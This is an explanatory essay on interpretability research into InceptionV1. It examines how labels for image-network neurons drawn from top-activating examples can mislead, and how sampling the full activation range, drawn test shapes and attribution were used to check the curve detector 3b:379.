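# Top-Activating Examples and the Full Activation Range in Labelling Neurons

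## Neurons, activations and labels in an image network

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from input to answer. One common approach studies the network's internal units, called neurons, one at a time. A researcher runs a large collection of inputs through the network, picks out the few that activate a neuron most strongly, and names the neuron after what they have in common, such as "curve detector" or "dog-head detector". Researchers then use that name to describe the neuron, including when they explain how later neurons work. But the inputs used to choose the name are a tiny share of those that activate the neuron, and they may not be representative of the rest.

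Much of the detailed work on this problem used InceptionV1, a network that *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced as GoogLeNet. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs a probability for each of 1,000 categories, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. It was trained on about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, each labelled with one correct category. The data contain no other labels, and nobody specified what the neurons between input and output should respond to, so any name for a neuron has to come from someone who studies its behaviour after training.

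The network is small and old by now. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) said they used it because its neurons seem unusually meaningful, though they did not yet know why. This is a reason for a little caution, because a network picked for having neurons that look easy to name is a favourable case for naming neurons.

### Channels, positions and crops

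InceptionV1 has 22 layers with learned weights, nearly all of them convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of a grid laid over the image. A filter and its outputs at all positions make up a channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes a layer's output as a block of numbers, with two dimensions for the position in the image and a third for the channel. The layer mixed3b, for example, has a 28 by 28 grid and 480 channels, so a single image produces 784 activations for each channel, one per position.

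Some of the earlier articles use "neuron" for one channel at one position. Later ones use it for the whole channel, which makes sense for labelling because the filter is the same at every position. Here, "neuron" (or "unit") means the whole channel. A code such as 3b:379 means channel 379 of mixed3b, which researchers labelled a curve detector.

Each activation depends on only part of the image, its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the width of that part for a stack of layers:

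r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁s₂…sₗ₋₁

Here kₗ is the width of the filter in layer l, and each s is a stride, the number of steps a layer's filter moves from one position to the next. Where a network has parallel paths, as InceptionV1 does, the widest path determines the result. With the filter sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list, the sum for mixed3b is 91 pixels: 6 from the opening 7-wide filter, 4 from the pooling step after it, 8 each from a 3-wide filter and another pooling step, 32 each from two 5-wide filters, and the final 1.

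One activation in mixed3b reflects a patch of at most 91 by 91 pixels, about a sixth of the image's area, so articles about such neurons usually show crops as examples. If a neuron fires at a position over a shop sign in a photograph of a street, the parts of the street outside the patch don't affect that activation.

### From pre-activation to activation range

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron's activation as a linear combination of the neurons in the previous layer, followed by a function called ReLU. The network multiplies each nearby activation in the previous layer by a positive or negative weight, sums the products and adds a constant to get the pre-activation. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so pre-activations of 40, −3 and −200 become activations of 40, 0 and 0. A neuron "fires" when its activation is above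 zero.

The neuron's output is zero in both cases in that example, but its pre-activations differ. It came close to firing at −3, while something in the crop strongly inhibited it at −200. Describing the neuron's full behaviour therefore requires looking at the pre-activations too. The activation range, or spectrum, covers all the values a neuron takes over a dataset, from the most negative pre-activation to the maximum.

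A mixed3b neuron has an activation at each of 784 positions in an image, so 1.2 million images give it about 940 million activations. If it fired at only one position in a hundred, it would still fire more than nine million times, and a display of its ten strongest examples would leave out nearly all of them.

### Ways of looking at a neuron

A dataset example is a real input, often a crop, shown with the activation it causes. Researchers usually sort the examples and display the few with the highest values, called the top-activating examples, but the method doesn't require this. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) points out that a dataset lets researchers look across the whole spectrum and see what activates the neuron to different extents. The weakness of dataset examples, at any activation level, is that a real crop contains many things at once. If a neuron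 fires on ten crops of dogs on lawns, the crops alone don't show whether it is responding to the dogs or the grass.

Feature visualization, the method described in the 2017 article of that name, generates an image that strongly activates a neuron. It starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation, for 2,560 steps in the article. Without further constraints, the result tends to be fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but looks like nothing in particular. "Feature Visualization" therefore shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at random during the process, so that only patterns robust to such changes survive. What appears in the finished picture is there because it helped to raise the activation, which makes the picture much better evidence of cause than a photograph. But the picture represents the extreme top of the activation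 range, possibly beyond anything in the dataset, and by itself it is no evidence about what produces a weak activation.

For a particular input, attribution calculates which parts of the input, or which earlier neurons, caused an activation. Between adjacent layers the calculation is simple. Each earlier neuron's activation multiplied by its weight gives the amount by which that neuron raised or lowered the pre-activation. Across more layers, the calculation needs approximations. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* treats attribution between adjacent layers as well-founded, but acknowledges that recent work had found many attribution methods unreliable.

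Some neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, so no single name fits them. These neurons are called polysemantic. The standard example is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. According to Olah and colleagues, its feature visualizations contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which suggests that the neuron isn't responding to a subtle property that cats and cars share. A neuron isn't polysemantic if its varied inputs are all cases of one concept. For example, another InceptionV1 neuron fires for dog heads facing either left or right.

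Polysemantic neurons are one reason some researchers have moved from neurons to other units of analysis. *Zoom In* had already acknowledged that a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons in a layer, might be the better unit. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active parts, to split some of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons into parts with more uniform meanings. These parts still need labels, so the problem of choosing labels remains.

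### What a label claims

"This neuron detects curves" sounds like one statement. It can mean at least four:

- When the neuron fires strongly, the crop contains a curve.
- Curves cause the firing, as opposed to something that tends to accompany curves.
- Curves usually make the neuron fire.
- Nothing except curves makes it fire.

None of these claims guarantees the others, and each needs different evidence. Top-activating examples are direct evidence of what strong firing implies. To establish what causes the neuron to fire, a researcher has to intervene, either with feature visualization or by editing a crop. To find out whether curves usually make the neuron fire, a researcher has to collect curves, including those that leave the neuron at zero. Testing whether anything else makes it fire requires looking at the weak activations, because a second kind of input could activate the neuron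 weakly without ever reaching the top ten.

In their summary of the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues conclude that curves cause these neurons to fire and that each neuron responds to curves at its own angle. They don't rule out other inputs that make the neurons fire, but conclude that these must be rare or cause weaker activations. A neuron tuned to one orientation doesn't fire for most curves, so "curves usually make it fire" is false unless "curve" means "curve at the right angle". Labels often leave out this kind of qualification. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* makes a similar point about words in general. The network has several neurons for floppy ears, which appear to differ in the droopiness and length of the ear and in what surrounds it, and the label "floppy ear" doesn't distinguish between them.

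Researchers have published conflicting claims about whether networks contain "detectors", partly because they use different standards. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, describe two. One research group took the 60 images that activated a neuron most and counted the neuron as an object detector if more than 75% of those images showed the same thing. Another group required every member of the category to activate the neuron more than every non-member does. A neuron can easily meet the first standard and fall far short of the second. When Gale and colleagues applied a range of such measures to the same neurons in AlexNet, an earlier image classifier, the results diverged. The field has not settled on a single measure since then, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) brought 19 existing evaluation methods into a common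 framework.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues that it can be useful to think of a neuron as a detector even if it sometimes misfires. This seems right, since no detector is perfect, but a label doesn't show how imperfect the neuron is. A neuron labelled as a curve detector might miss an occasional curve, or it might mostly do something else.

### An invented neuron

Suppose a researcher looks at the three image crops that activate a neuron most strongly and labels the neuron "detects wheels". Here are those three crops with nine others from the same dataset. The neuron and all the numbers are made up.

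| Crop | Pre-activation | Activation | Wheel in the crop? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bicycle wheel from the side | 94 | 94 | yes |
| Another bicycle wheel from the side | 91 | 91 | yes |
| Wooden cart wheel | 88 | 88 | yes |
| Open umbrella from below | 41 | 41 | no |
| Daisy from above | 33 | 33 | no |
| Garden fence | 12 | 12 | no |
| Cat's whiskers | 9 | 9 | no |
| Car wheel with a solid hubcap | −6 | 0 | yes |
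| Muddy tractor wheel | −15 | 0 | yes |
| Wheel of a toy car | −22 | 0 | yes |
| Bicycle wheel seen edge-on | −40 | 0 | yes |
| Clear sky | −70 | 0 | no |

Every crop with an activation above 80 shows a wheel, so the label is true if it means that strong firing implies a wheel. It is false if it means that wheels usually make the neuron fire, because four of the seven wheels leave the activation at zero. It is also false if it means that only wheels make the neuron fire, because four of the seven crops with a positive activation contain no wheel.

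The table can't show what causes the activation, so the researcher edits the top crop. Painting out the tyre and rim, leaving only the spokes, lowers the activation from 94 to 89. Restoring the rim and painting out the spokes lowers it to 4. The neuron was therefore responding to the spokes, which are usually found in wheels. "Thin lines spreading from a point" would have been a better label. It covers the umbrella's ribs, the petals and the whiskers, and it explains why the hubcap failed. Only the fence fits it poorly, and the fence's activation is low. On that reading, the neuron isn't polysemantic, although its examples look unrelated under the label "wheel".

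The researcher described the three strongest crops correctly but wrongly treated them as a sample of everything else that makes the neuron fire. A longer list of top crops might not have helped. In a dataset with many bicycles, the ten strongest crops could all be spoked wheels, while thousands of umbrellas, flowers and fences activate the neuron less strongly.

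## How InceptionV1 neurons were labelled from their strongest examples

Researchers knew most of the ways a neuron's strongest examples can mislead before anyone began labelling InceptionV1. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) wanted to describe neurons beyond the first layer of small networks they had trained on handwritten digits and on patches of photographs 12 pixels wide. They reasoned that the pattern a neuron responds to most strongly might be a good first approximation of what the neuron does. The simplest way to find such a pattern is to search the data for the inputs with the highest activations. But a researcher then has to decide how many inputs to keep and work out what they have in common. Only part of each input may have caused the activation, and it is hard to tell which part by looking.

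So Erhan and colleagues stopped restricting the search to real inputs. They looked for

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where h(x) is the neuron's pre-activation for input x and ρ fixes the overall size of the input. This was an early form of feature visualization. They started the search from nine random images per neuron and mostly ended at the same pattern. That suggested that a neuron's response has a single peak, in which case a picture of the peak would describe the neuron well. On patches 20 pixels wide, however, the search no longer settled on one pattern, and Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked only because their images were so simple. InceptionV1's images are 224 pixels wide.

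Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, objected that a single optimized picture doesn't show how much an input can vary and still activate the neuron. They instead displayed the nine real image crops that most strongly activated each channel of a network trained on ImageNet. Beside each crop they put a projection, made by running the activation backwards through the network to the pixels, to show which structures had contributed. For one channel in the fifth layer, the crops appeared to have little in common, but the projections highlighted the grass in the background. Someone with only the crops would probably have studied the foreground objects and either given up on labelling the neuron or called it polysemantic.

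In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used the 60-image standard described earlier. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to name the common theme of a neuron's images in their own words and mark the images that didn't fit. In each layer, about 60% of the neurons had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images. Zhou and colleagues called the share of images that fitted the theme "precision", but it is precision at an extremely high threshold, because 60 images are only 0.03% of the roughly 200,000 they had gathered for finding strong activations. They also added three images with strongly negative scores, which workers had to reject before they could submit. This tested whether workers were paying attention, but not how often people find a theme in images that have none.

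### "Feature Visualization" and the diversity term

By 2017 researchers could choose between real examples and optimized pictures, and *Feature Visualization* discusses the trade-off. It orders the methods by how tightly they constrain the picture, from optimization with almost no constraint to choosing real images from a dataset. With almost no constraint, the picture avoids misleading correlations but may resemble nothing in a real photograph. Tighter constraints make the picture more realistic but bring the misleading correlations back.

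Real examples are also more varied because they cover the whole activation range, and the article calls this a big advantage. The advice to look beyond the strongest examples was therefore published before most of InceptionV1 was labelled.

To get more variety out of optimization, the article adds a diversity term. The program optimizes several pictures together and rewards them for being different. For each picture it first computes a Gram matrix, a table with one entry for each pair of channels i and j in a layer:

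Gᵢⱼ = Σₓ,ᵧ A[x, y, i] · A[x, y, j]

Here A[x, y, i] is the activation of channel i at position (x, y). An entry is large if the two channels fire strongly at the same positions. Since the sum runs over all positions, the table records which patterns occur together and discards where they occur. Moving the same curve to another corner of the picture barely changes it, so a picture can't count as different merely because its contents have moved. The diversity term then compares the tables of every two pictures a and b:

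C = − Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} (vec Gₐ · vec G_b) / (‖vec Gₐ‖ ‖vec G_b‖)

"Vec" means writing the table out as one long list of numbers. Each fraction is the cosine similarity of two tables. It is 1 when the tables have the same proportions, and it is never below 0 because activations are never negative. Four pictures make 12 ordered pairs, so C ranges from −12, when all four match, to 0. The program maximizes C together with the neuron's activation.

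The article's best demonstration is neuron 4a:143. Ordinary optimization produced a picture with two eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the neuron responds to the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some pictures had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges, but the fur texture remained, so the label changed to something like "mostly fur". A comparison with dataset examples showed that this label was broadly correct. One of the examples was a spoon similar in texture and colour to dog fur.

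The spoon is probably the most informative crop. It counts against the label "dog head" and slightly against "fur", since the neuron evidently responds to a texture and colour that fur usually has and a spoon occasionally has.

For other neurons, the extra pictures widened the label without changing it much. Neuron 4a:97 produced four curvy patterns and 5a:9 produced several kinds of ball, so one idea still covers each neuron's pictures. No single idea covers the pictures for the polysemantic neuron 4e:55, which showed cats, foxes and cars. The 2020 description of the same neuron doesn't mention foxes. Such a list depends on which pictures came up and who was looking at them.

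The article notes that the pressure to make the pictures different can add things unrelated to the neuron, such as eyes. A missing element is therefore better evidence than an added one. If a picture without eyes still activates 4a:143 strongly, the neuron doesn't need eyes, but an eye in one picture out of four may be there only to set that picture apart.

The diversity term reveals more of the variety among inputs that activate the neuron strongly, but it does little for the rest of the range because the program is still maximizing the activation. A second kind of input will appear only if it activates the neuron strongly or if the diversity term is weighted heavily. An input that never takes the neuron beyond a third of its maximum could easily be missing from all four pictures.

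In announcing *Feature Visualization*, Google claimed that the researchers could visualize what every neuron in the network detects, which is a stronger claim than the article makes. The article's appendix has pictures of all the units in layers 3a to 5b, but a picture of what activates a neuron most is much less than an account of what the neuron detects.

### The catalogue of the first five layers

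In 2020 the Circuits project, a collaboration to reverse engineer neural networks by studying individual neurons and their connections, published a catalogue of the 1,056 neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers. The researchers sorted the neurons into families such as colour-contrast detectors, line detectors, curve detectors and boundary detectors. They looked at feature visualizations and dataset examples, and at how each neuron is built from the previous layer and used by the next. These connections are a different kind of evidence from the image crops that activate a neuron most strongly, so the labels did not rest on those crops alone.

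The researchers acknowledged that their effort was very uneven. They planned whole articles on a few neurons but gave many others only a few minutes of cursory inspection, understandably, since even five minutes per neuron comes to 88 hours. They called the families ad hoc and suspected that some were real, while others were categories of convenience or ones they had low confidence in. They compared the feature visualization that stands for a neuron to a variable name in a program, because it is easier to remember than a number but isn't meant to capture everything the neuron does. Readers who see only the name "boundary detector" in a later article will miss these caveats.

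*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later examined neurons in the same five layers. The catalogue had no category for one of them, neuron 44 of conv2d1, the second layer. The paper found it quite polysemantic and used a sparse autoencoder to split it into brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and edge-like patterns. Neuron 3b:376 responds to boundaries but prefers fur on one side, and the autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Labelling 3b:376 a "boundary detector" would be correct but would omit its preference for fur. The paper sampled its dataset examples at random from ten evenly spaced intervals between zero and the maximum activation, because top examples can be misleading.

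*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), from the same project, describes the labelling routine most explicitly. It covers 15 neurons in mixed3a that fire where fine detail on one side meets a smooth or blurry area on the other. The researchers used feature visualization to show what causes the neurons to fire. To check that they hadn't misread the optimized images, they then looked at the ImageNet crops that most activated one of the neurons, 3a:136. Many showed a sharp object against a blurred background, such as a hummingbird's head or the latticework of a microphone, which would also fit the label "object boundary". But the top crops also included the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen and the text of a watermark, and this variety was enough to rule out that label.

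The researchers also varied the orientation and frequencies of artificial patterns and measured the neurons' responses, which is good evidence that the labels describe something the neurons respond to systematically. Their argument that the neurons have no other function is weaker. They used the diversity term and were reasonably confident that any sensitivity to other patterns would have shown up in the pictures. That is plausible for patterns that activate a neuron strongly, but the limit described above applies to patterns that activate it weakly.

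Neurons can also be labelled without a researcher choosing the names. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) scores each neuron against a fixed list of concepts that people have outlined in images. The score is the area where the neuron's strong response and the outlined concept overlap, divided by the area that either of them covers. In a network trained to classify scenes, unit 150 counts as an airplane detector with a score of 9.0%. This method is consistent and uses many images, but it can only give names on the list. When the Circuits researchers compared its labels with their own, its best match for 3b:372 was "cat", although the neuron appeared to detect whiskers pointing left. Their label is probably better, because a neuron that receives input from at most 91 by 91 pixels is more likely to be detecting whiskers than whole cats.

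### Microscope and the case of 4a:406

In April 2020 OpenAI launched Microscope, a website with visualizations of every significant layer and neuron in a set of well-known vision networks, including InceptionV1. According to InfoQ (2020), the site showed feature visualizations, the dataset images that made each neuron fire strongly, and plots of responses to families of artificial images. OpenAI said Microscope cut the time to explore a neuron from minutes to seconds. The site also gave every neuron its own link, so that readers could check what a researcher claimed about it.

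OpenAI gave the example that neuron 4c:447 is a car detector built from a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237. Readers can look up all three neurons at once, which is better than taking the claim on trust. But they will see the neurons' strongest examples, which were probably the basis for the labels. If 4b:373 also fires weakly on something other than wheels, both the labeller and the reader will miss it.

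Dataset examples can also correct a label that came from another method. Neuron 4a:406 looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, with a confusing secondary response to curves at two other angles. Its dataset examples showed the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the Circuits researchers concluded that it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. A tilted rim appears in a photograph as an ellipse, which has edges at many angles, and this may explain the secondary response.

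The new label is an improvement, but it isn't the only one that fits. "Cup and pan tops" and "tilted circles" both describe the crops, but only "tilted circles" would include a hoop lying on the grass. The researchers used this neuron to show that interpretation can be subjective. To choose between the labels, someone would have to collect images of tilted circles that aren't kitchenware and measure how strongly the neuron activates on them.

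### The argument from top examples to a label

Suppose a researcher sees fur in all nine of a neuron's top crops and calls it a fur detector. If she means the label in its fullest sense, her argument has six premises:

1. The top-activating examples share a property more often than chance would explain.
2. That property causes the neuron to fire, as opposed to something that accompanies it.
3. Weaker activations come from weaker instances of the same property.
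4. The strongest examples in other data would show the same property.
5. Inputs with the property usually make the neuron fire.
6. The strong activations are the ones that matter to the network.

Premise 1 is usually the easiest to defend. If one crop in ten contains fur, nine random crops will all contain it about once in a billion tries. But researchers choose the property after seeing the crops, and some properties are very broad. If half of all crops contain something round, nine random crops will all do so about once in 512 tries. With 50 equally broad properties to choose from, the chance that at least one fits all nine could be almost 10%. So a shared property is good evidence only if it is specific. *Feature Visualization* also notes that random combinations of neurons often look meaningful, though less often than single neurons do.

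Top examples alone can't establish premise 2. The grass in Zeiler and Fergus's crops and the spokes of the hypothetical wheel neuron are both reasons to be cautious about it.

Premise 3 is based on the single peak that Erhan and colleagues thought they had found. If the response has only one peak, every weaker activation lies somewhere on its slopes. The premise makes good sense for curves, which can be too flat, broken or at the wrong angle. A weak instance of a cat is less clear. A cat half hidden behind a sofa might count, but if a fox counts too, and then anything with pointed ears, nothing could refute the premise. A fair test has to define a weak instance before anyone looks at the activations. Researchers later tested premises 2 and 3 at length on the curve detector 3b:379.

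Premise 4 concerns the dataset, which limits what images can appear among a neuron's strongest examples. ImageNet has many dogs, so a neuron that responds to fur-like texture will have dogs among its strongest examples. If the dataset were a collection of kitchen photographs, the strongest examples for 4a:143 might all be spoons.

Premise 5 goes in the other direction, from the property to the neuron firing, and it depends on what "fire" means. Gale and colleagues listed 15 units in InceptionV1's layer 4e that others had identified as object detectors. Each had a positive activation for at least 97% of the images of its object, so premise 5 holds easily if "fire" means any positive activation. But each also had a positive activation for between 72% and 97% of the other images. A positive activation is therefore nearly useless for detecting the object, and premise 5 only becomes interesting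 with a higher threshold.

Unlike the other premises, Premise 6 concerns what the later layers do with the neuron's output. An activation of 90 changes the next layer's pre-activation 30 times as much as an activation of 3 does through the same weight. But if activations of 3 are thousands of times as common, it is not obvious which matter more.

Few labels need all six premises. The table lists what each sense of "this neuron detects fur" requires.

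| What the label claims | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Strong firing means that there is fur in the crop | Premise 1 |
| Fur causes the strong firing | Premises 1 and 2 |
| Fur usually makes the neuron fire | Premise 5 |
| Nothing except fur makes it fire | Premises 1, 2 and 3 |
| Later neurons receive information about fur from this one | Premises 1 and 2, and either 3 or 6 |
| Any of these, for data other than the dataset searched | The same premises in the new data, including premise 4 for claims that rest on top examples |

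The last claim about the network itself is that later neurons receive information about fur. OpenAI made the same kind of claim about 4c:447 and its wheels and windows. This claim can be true even if premise 3 is false. If a neuron fires weakly on things other than fur, but those weak activations hardly affect the next layer, "fur detector" is still a reasonable name for its role. The name is also reasonable if fur causes the weak activations too, however much they affect the next layer. It becomes doubtful when something other than fur causes the weak activations and they have a substantial effect on the next layer.

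A single mistake can make several premises false. For the invented neuron, the label "wheel" made premises 2, 3 and 5 false, and a better label corrected nearly all of the errors. Mistakes are harder to fix when a neuron is polysemantic. Suppose cats activate a neuron up to 100 and cars only up to 40. The label "cat" then correctly describes what causes the strong activations but not what causes many of the weak ones, and no other single word would be better.

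Premises 3 and 4 can also fail separately, and a check for one can miss a failure of the other. For example, a neuron might respond to cats at every level of activation in a dataset of pets, so sampling the whole range would reveal no problem. The same neuron might still fire most strongly on traffic cones in a dataset of street scenes, which sampling only the pet dataset would not reveal.

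## Checking a curve detector across its whole range

Premise 3 holds that weaker activations come from weaker instances of the same property. The most thorough test of it is probably the one on the curve detector 3b:379. In 2020 the Circuits researchers published a study of the ten curve detectors in mixed3b, and they did the slowest parts on this one neuron. Curve detectors suited such a study because curves are easy to draw artificially, the neurons are only a few layers from the pixels, and most researchers already accepted that networks contain edge detectors, which are fairly similar.

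Feature visualization of the curve detectors produced curves every time, even with the diversity term. The researchers considered this strong evidence that the neurons aren't polysemantic in the usual sense of responding about equally to unrelated things. But they worried that a neuron might behave quite differently at moderate activations, below its maximum. Or it might fire weakly for messy curves, as expected, and also for some second kind of input that no optimized picture would contain. So they looked at how 3b:379 responds to ImageNet images at every level of activation.

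### From clear curves to opposing curves

The neuron's mean pre-activation is about −200, and it fires in 11% of cases. That comes to about 86 of the 784 positions in an average image, or roughly 100 million firings over 1.2 million images. Above zero, the activations roughly follow an exponential distribution, which means that each further increase of a fixed size makes an activation rarer by the same factor:

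P(activation > a) ≈ 0.11 · e^(−a/τ)

τ is the neuron's average activation when it fires. If the formula held exactly and the firings were independent, 63% of firings would be below τ, and the ten strongest out of 100 million would be about 16 to 19 times τ. Neighbouring positions cover almost the same patch, so the firings aren't independent and the real ratio is probably somewhat lower. Even so, most crops that make the neuron fire probably activate it less than a tenth as strongly as any in the top ten.

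The researchers randomly sampled crops from different levels of activation and arranged them in a grid. The strongest activations came from curves that resembled the neuron's feature visualization. Weakly positive activations came from curves that were too flat, at slightly the wrong angle, or flawed in some other way. Around a pre-activation of zero, most crops showed straight lines or no arcs, though a few showed curves about 45 degrees off the preferred orientation. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees off.

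At the negative end of the range, a clear curve facing the wrong way produces lower values than a crop with no curve, because it inhibits the neuron. According to Olah and colleagues, a mixed3b curve detector has positive weights from earlier curve detectors with similar orientations and negative weights from those with opposing orientations at each point along the preferred curve. Activations after ReLU would not have shown this difference.

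The crops are in the order that premise 3 predicts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because anyone studying a sorted grid knows which end has the higher activations. They might judge the same faint arc to be an imperfect curve among the weakly positive crops and no curve at all further down.

### The clock problem

Many of the crops that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks. Someone who saw only those crops could reasonably call it a clock detector, but the crops aren't enough to confirm that label because they don't show which part of each image activated the neuron.

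The researchers used attribution to find out. The neuron takes its input from a 5 by 5 window of positions in mixed3a, which has 256 channels, so attribution gives 6,400 products wᵢaᵢ, each a weight times an activation. These are too many to read, so the researchers turned them into a picture by running feature visualization again, this time searching for an image that activates the mixed3a neurons in proportion to |wᵢaᵢ|, the size of their contributions on this crop. Because the absolute value ignores the sign, the picture also shows what reduced the neuron's activation.

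The pictures showed curves, and the researchers concluded that the curves in the crops cause the neuron to fire. On a clock, the rim is the obvious candidate for such a curve. Olah and colleagues put the preferred radius at around 60 pixels. A full circle of that size is about 120 pixels across, but the neuron receives input from at most 91 by 91 pixels, so its input can include only an arc of the rim and whatever is next to it.

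The marks around a clock's dial may also help excite the detector. Curve detectors in many vision models, including some trained on a dataset of places instead of ImageNet, seem to be slightly excited by short lines perpendicular to the curve. The researchers call this "combing". One of their hypotheses is that many important curves in the modern world have such lines, for example the spokes of a wheel or the markings on a clock. Another is that combing is a side effect of how the network builds curve detectors out of edge detectors. They don't favour any of their hypotheses. If the first is right, clocks are among the top examples because they have both a curve and perpendicular lines, and "curve detector" is a correct but slightly incomplete label.

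Attribution also has limits, one being that it simplifies the pre-activation to a sum of these products. The 5-wide filter takes its input from a smaller set of intermediate channels with their own ReLU, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the two sets of weights together ignores that ReLU. A bigger problem is that the picture uses feature visualization to show what the mixed3a neurons usually respond to. Some of the most important of those neurons are themselves early curve detectors, so if texture activated them by mistake, the picture would probably still contain a curve. Attribution is therefore good evidence that the rim of the clock matters more than the hands, but weaker evidence that a faint curve was present.

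### Sorting 800 crops by hand

To avoid the problem with the sorted grid, one of the researchers sorted more than 800 images into four classes without seeing their activations. The team had divided the activation range into bins 100 units wide and drawn the same number of images at random from each. A plain random sample of 800 would have included only about 88 images that made the neuron fire, nearly all of them weakly.

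| Class | What the image contains |
| --- | --- |
| Curve | A curve at a similar orientation to the feature visualization, across most of the image's width |
| Imperfect curve | A similar curve with at least one significant defect, such as being too flat, slightly off orientation or interrupted by an angle |
| Unrelated | No curve |
| Opposing curve | A curve more than 45 degrees away from the feature visualization |

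The researchers then compared the labels with the activations and found that the classes separated cleanly. This is much better evidence for premise 3 than the grid, because the labeller couldn't see the activations and so couldn't be influenced by them. But the labelling was not blind to the hypothesis. The labeller already knew the neuron well, and the definition of an imperfect curve uses the same defects that the researchers saw in the grid's weakly activating crops. There was also only one labeller, so the study doesn't measure how often two people would agree on what counts as a slightly defective curve.

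Taking equal numbers from each bin also has a drawback. The sample shows what share of the images at a given activation are curves, but not directly what share of all curves reach that activation, because weak activations are far more common than strong ones. The researchers gave no precision-recall curve because labelling errors among the weak cases would have dominated the recall.

The neuron also activated on many images labelled as neither curves nor imperfect curves. The researchers checked the attribution for these and found that many contained subtle curves the labeller had missed. He reported that after hundreds of curves he had begun to see afterimages and couldn't tell faint curves from illusions. The researchers suggested that 3b:379 seems to be a "superhuman" curve detector in such cases.

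They may be right. A filter that measures every patch the same way could easily find faint contours that a tired person misses. But they took this second look at images that counted against the label, using a method that tends to draw curves anyway. A fairer test would have mixed these images with others that left the neuron well below zero and asked someone new to look for faint curves in both groups. If faint curves at the right angle were equally common in both, they wouldn't explain why the neuron fired for only one group.

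### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

Clear curves are rare in ImageNet crops, so the dataset is poorly suited to studying how the neuron responds when there definitely is a curve. The researchers first rotated real images that activate a curve detector and measured the responses of the whole family of curve detectors. Each neuron's response formed a smooth bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, another started.

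Rotation also helps distinguish a curve detector from a clock detector. A crop showing part of a clock still contains the rim, numerals and hands after it is rotated, so a clock detector insensitive to orientation should keep firing, while a curve detector tuned to one angle should stop.

Next the researchers drew their own curves, varying the orientation and radius, and plotted 3b:379's response to every combination. Some of these simple drawings produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average for the dataset. The drawings that produced the strongest responses were similar in orientation and curvature to the feature visualization. The drawings had no dials or backgrounds, so nothing that usually accompanies curves in photographs can explain the response. The researchers also varied the colour of the shapes and whether they were filled in, which had little effect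 on the response.

Tighter curves activated the neuron over a wider range of orientations. This makes geometric sense, because an arc that bends more contains more orientations, and a full circle contains all of them. A straight edge, which is a curve of infinite radius, produced a partial response in a narrow band of orientations.

This raised the possibility that the neuron responds to any shape at the right angle. The researchers couldn't draw every shape, but they thought sharp corners were a good test. The neuron responded noticeably when one arm of the corner lined up with its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole corner came closest to that curve. They then drew a series of shapes from sharp corners to smooth arcs. The maximum response rose with each rounder shape.

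Within this set of shapes, the test of premise 3 is about as clean as it could be, because geometry defines what a weaker instance is and nobody has to judge it by eye.

 

Using the drawings, the researchers also found that small changes in orientation or curvature that a person could barely see sometimes shifted the response by several standard deviations. They called the neurons fragile for this reason. A weak activation therefore doesn't always mean a visibly worse curve.

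Other researchers have reused these drawings. A radial tuning curve can summarize the results by plotting a neuron's response to each orientation as a distance from the centre of a circle. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) produced such plots for curve detectors in a vision transformer, a different kind of network, and found that each detector consistently activates for a specific angle.

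In InceptionV1, the plots for mixed3b have two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The Circuits researchers thought that "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves at two different orientations, help fill them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* repeated the test on features found by a sparse autoencoder and found curve detectors for several of the missing orientations. The autoencoder also split a double curve detector mainly into two single-curve features and one that was still double.

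In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, who include the person who labelled the 800 images, go further and argue that single neurons each show only a fragment of one continuous structure. They split the layer's activations into blocks of several directions instead of single directions, and found one block that stayed active for curves at every orientation. The position within the block indicated the curve's angle. This suggests that 3b:379 captures one part of a representation it shares with the other curve detectors, which doesn't make its label wrong.

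### Does anything else make it fire?

The Circuits researchers claimed that curve detectors are pure, meaning that they aren't polysemantic and have no meaningful secondary function. This is a weaker claim than saying that only curves make them fire. The researchers accepted that edges and angles cause weak activations, but regarded these as a natural extension of how the network detects curves.

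A claim like that could become impossible to refute if every awkward example counted as a natural extension. The drawn shapes are a good defence against this, because they show that the response to a corner depends on how round it is and how well it lines up with the preferred curve. They also showed that curve detectors in two earlier layers, conv2d2 and mixed3a, respond weakly to curves 180 degrees away from the preferred orientation. The strongest examples would never have revealed these weak responses, which the researchers call "echoes". The drawings revealed no echoes in mixed3b.

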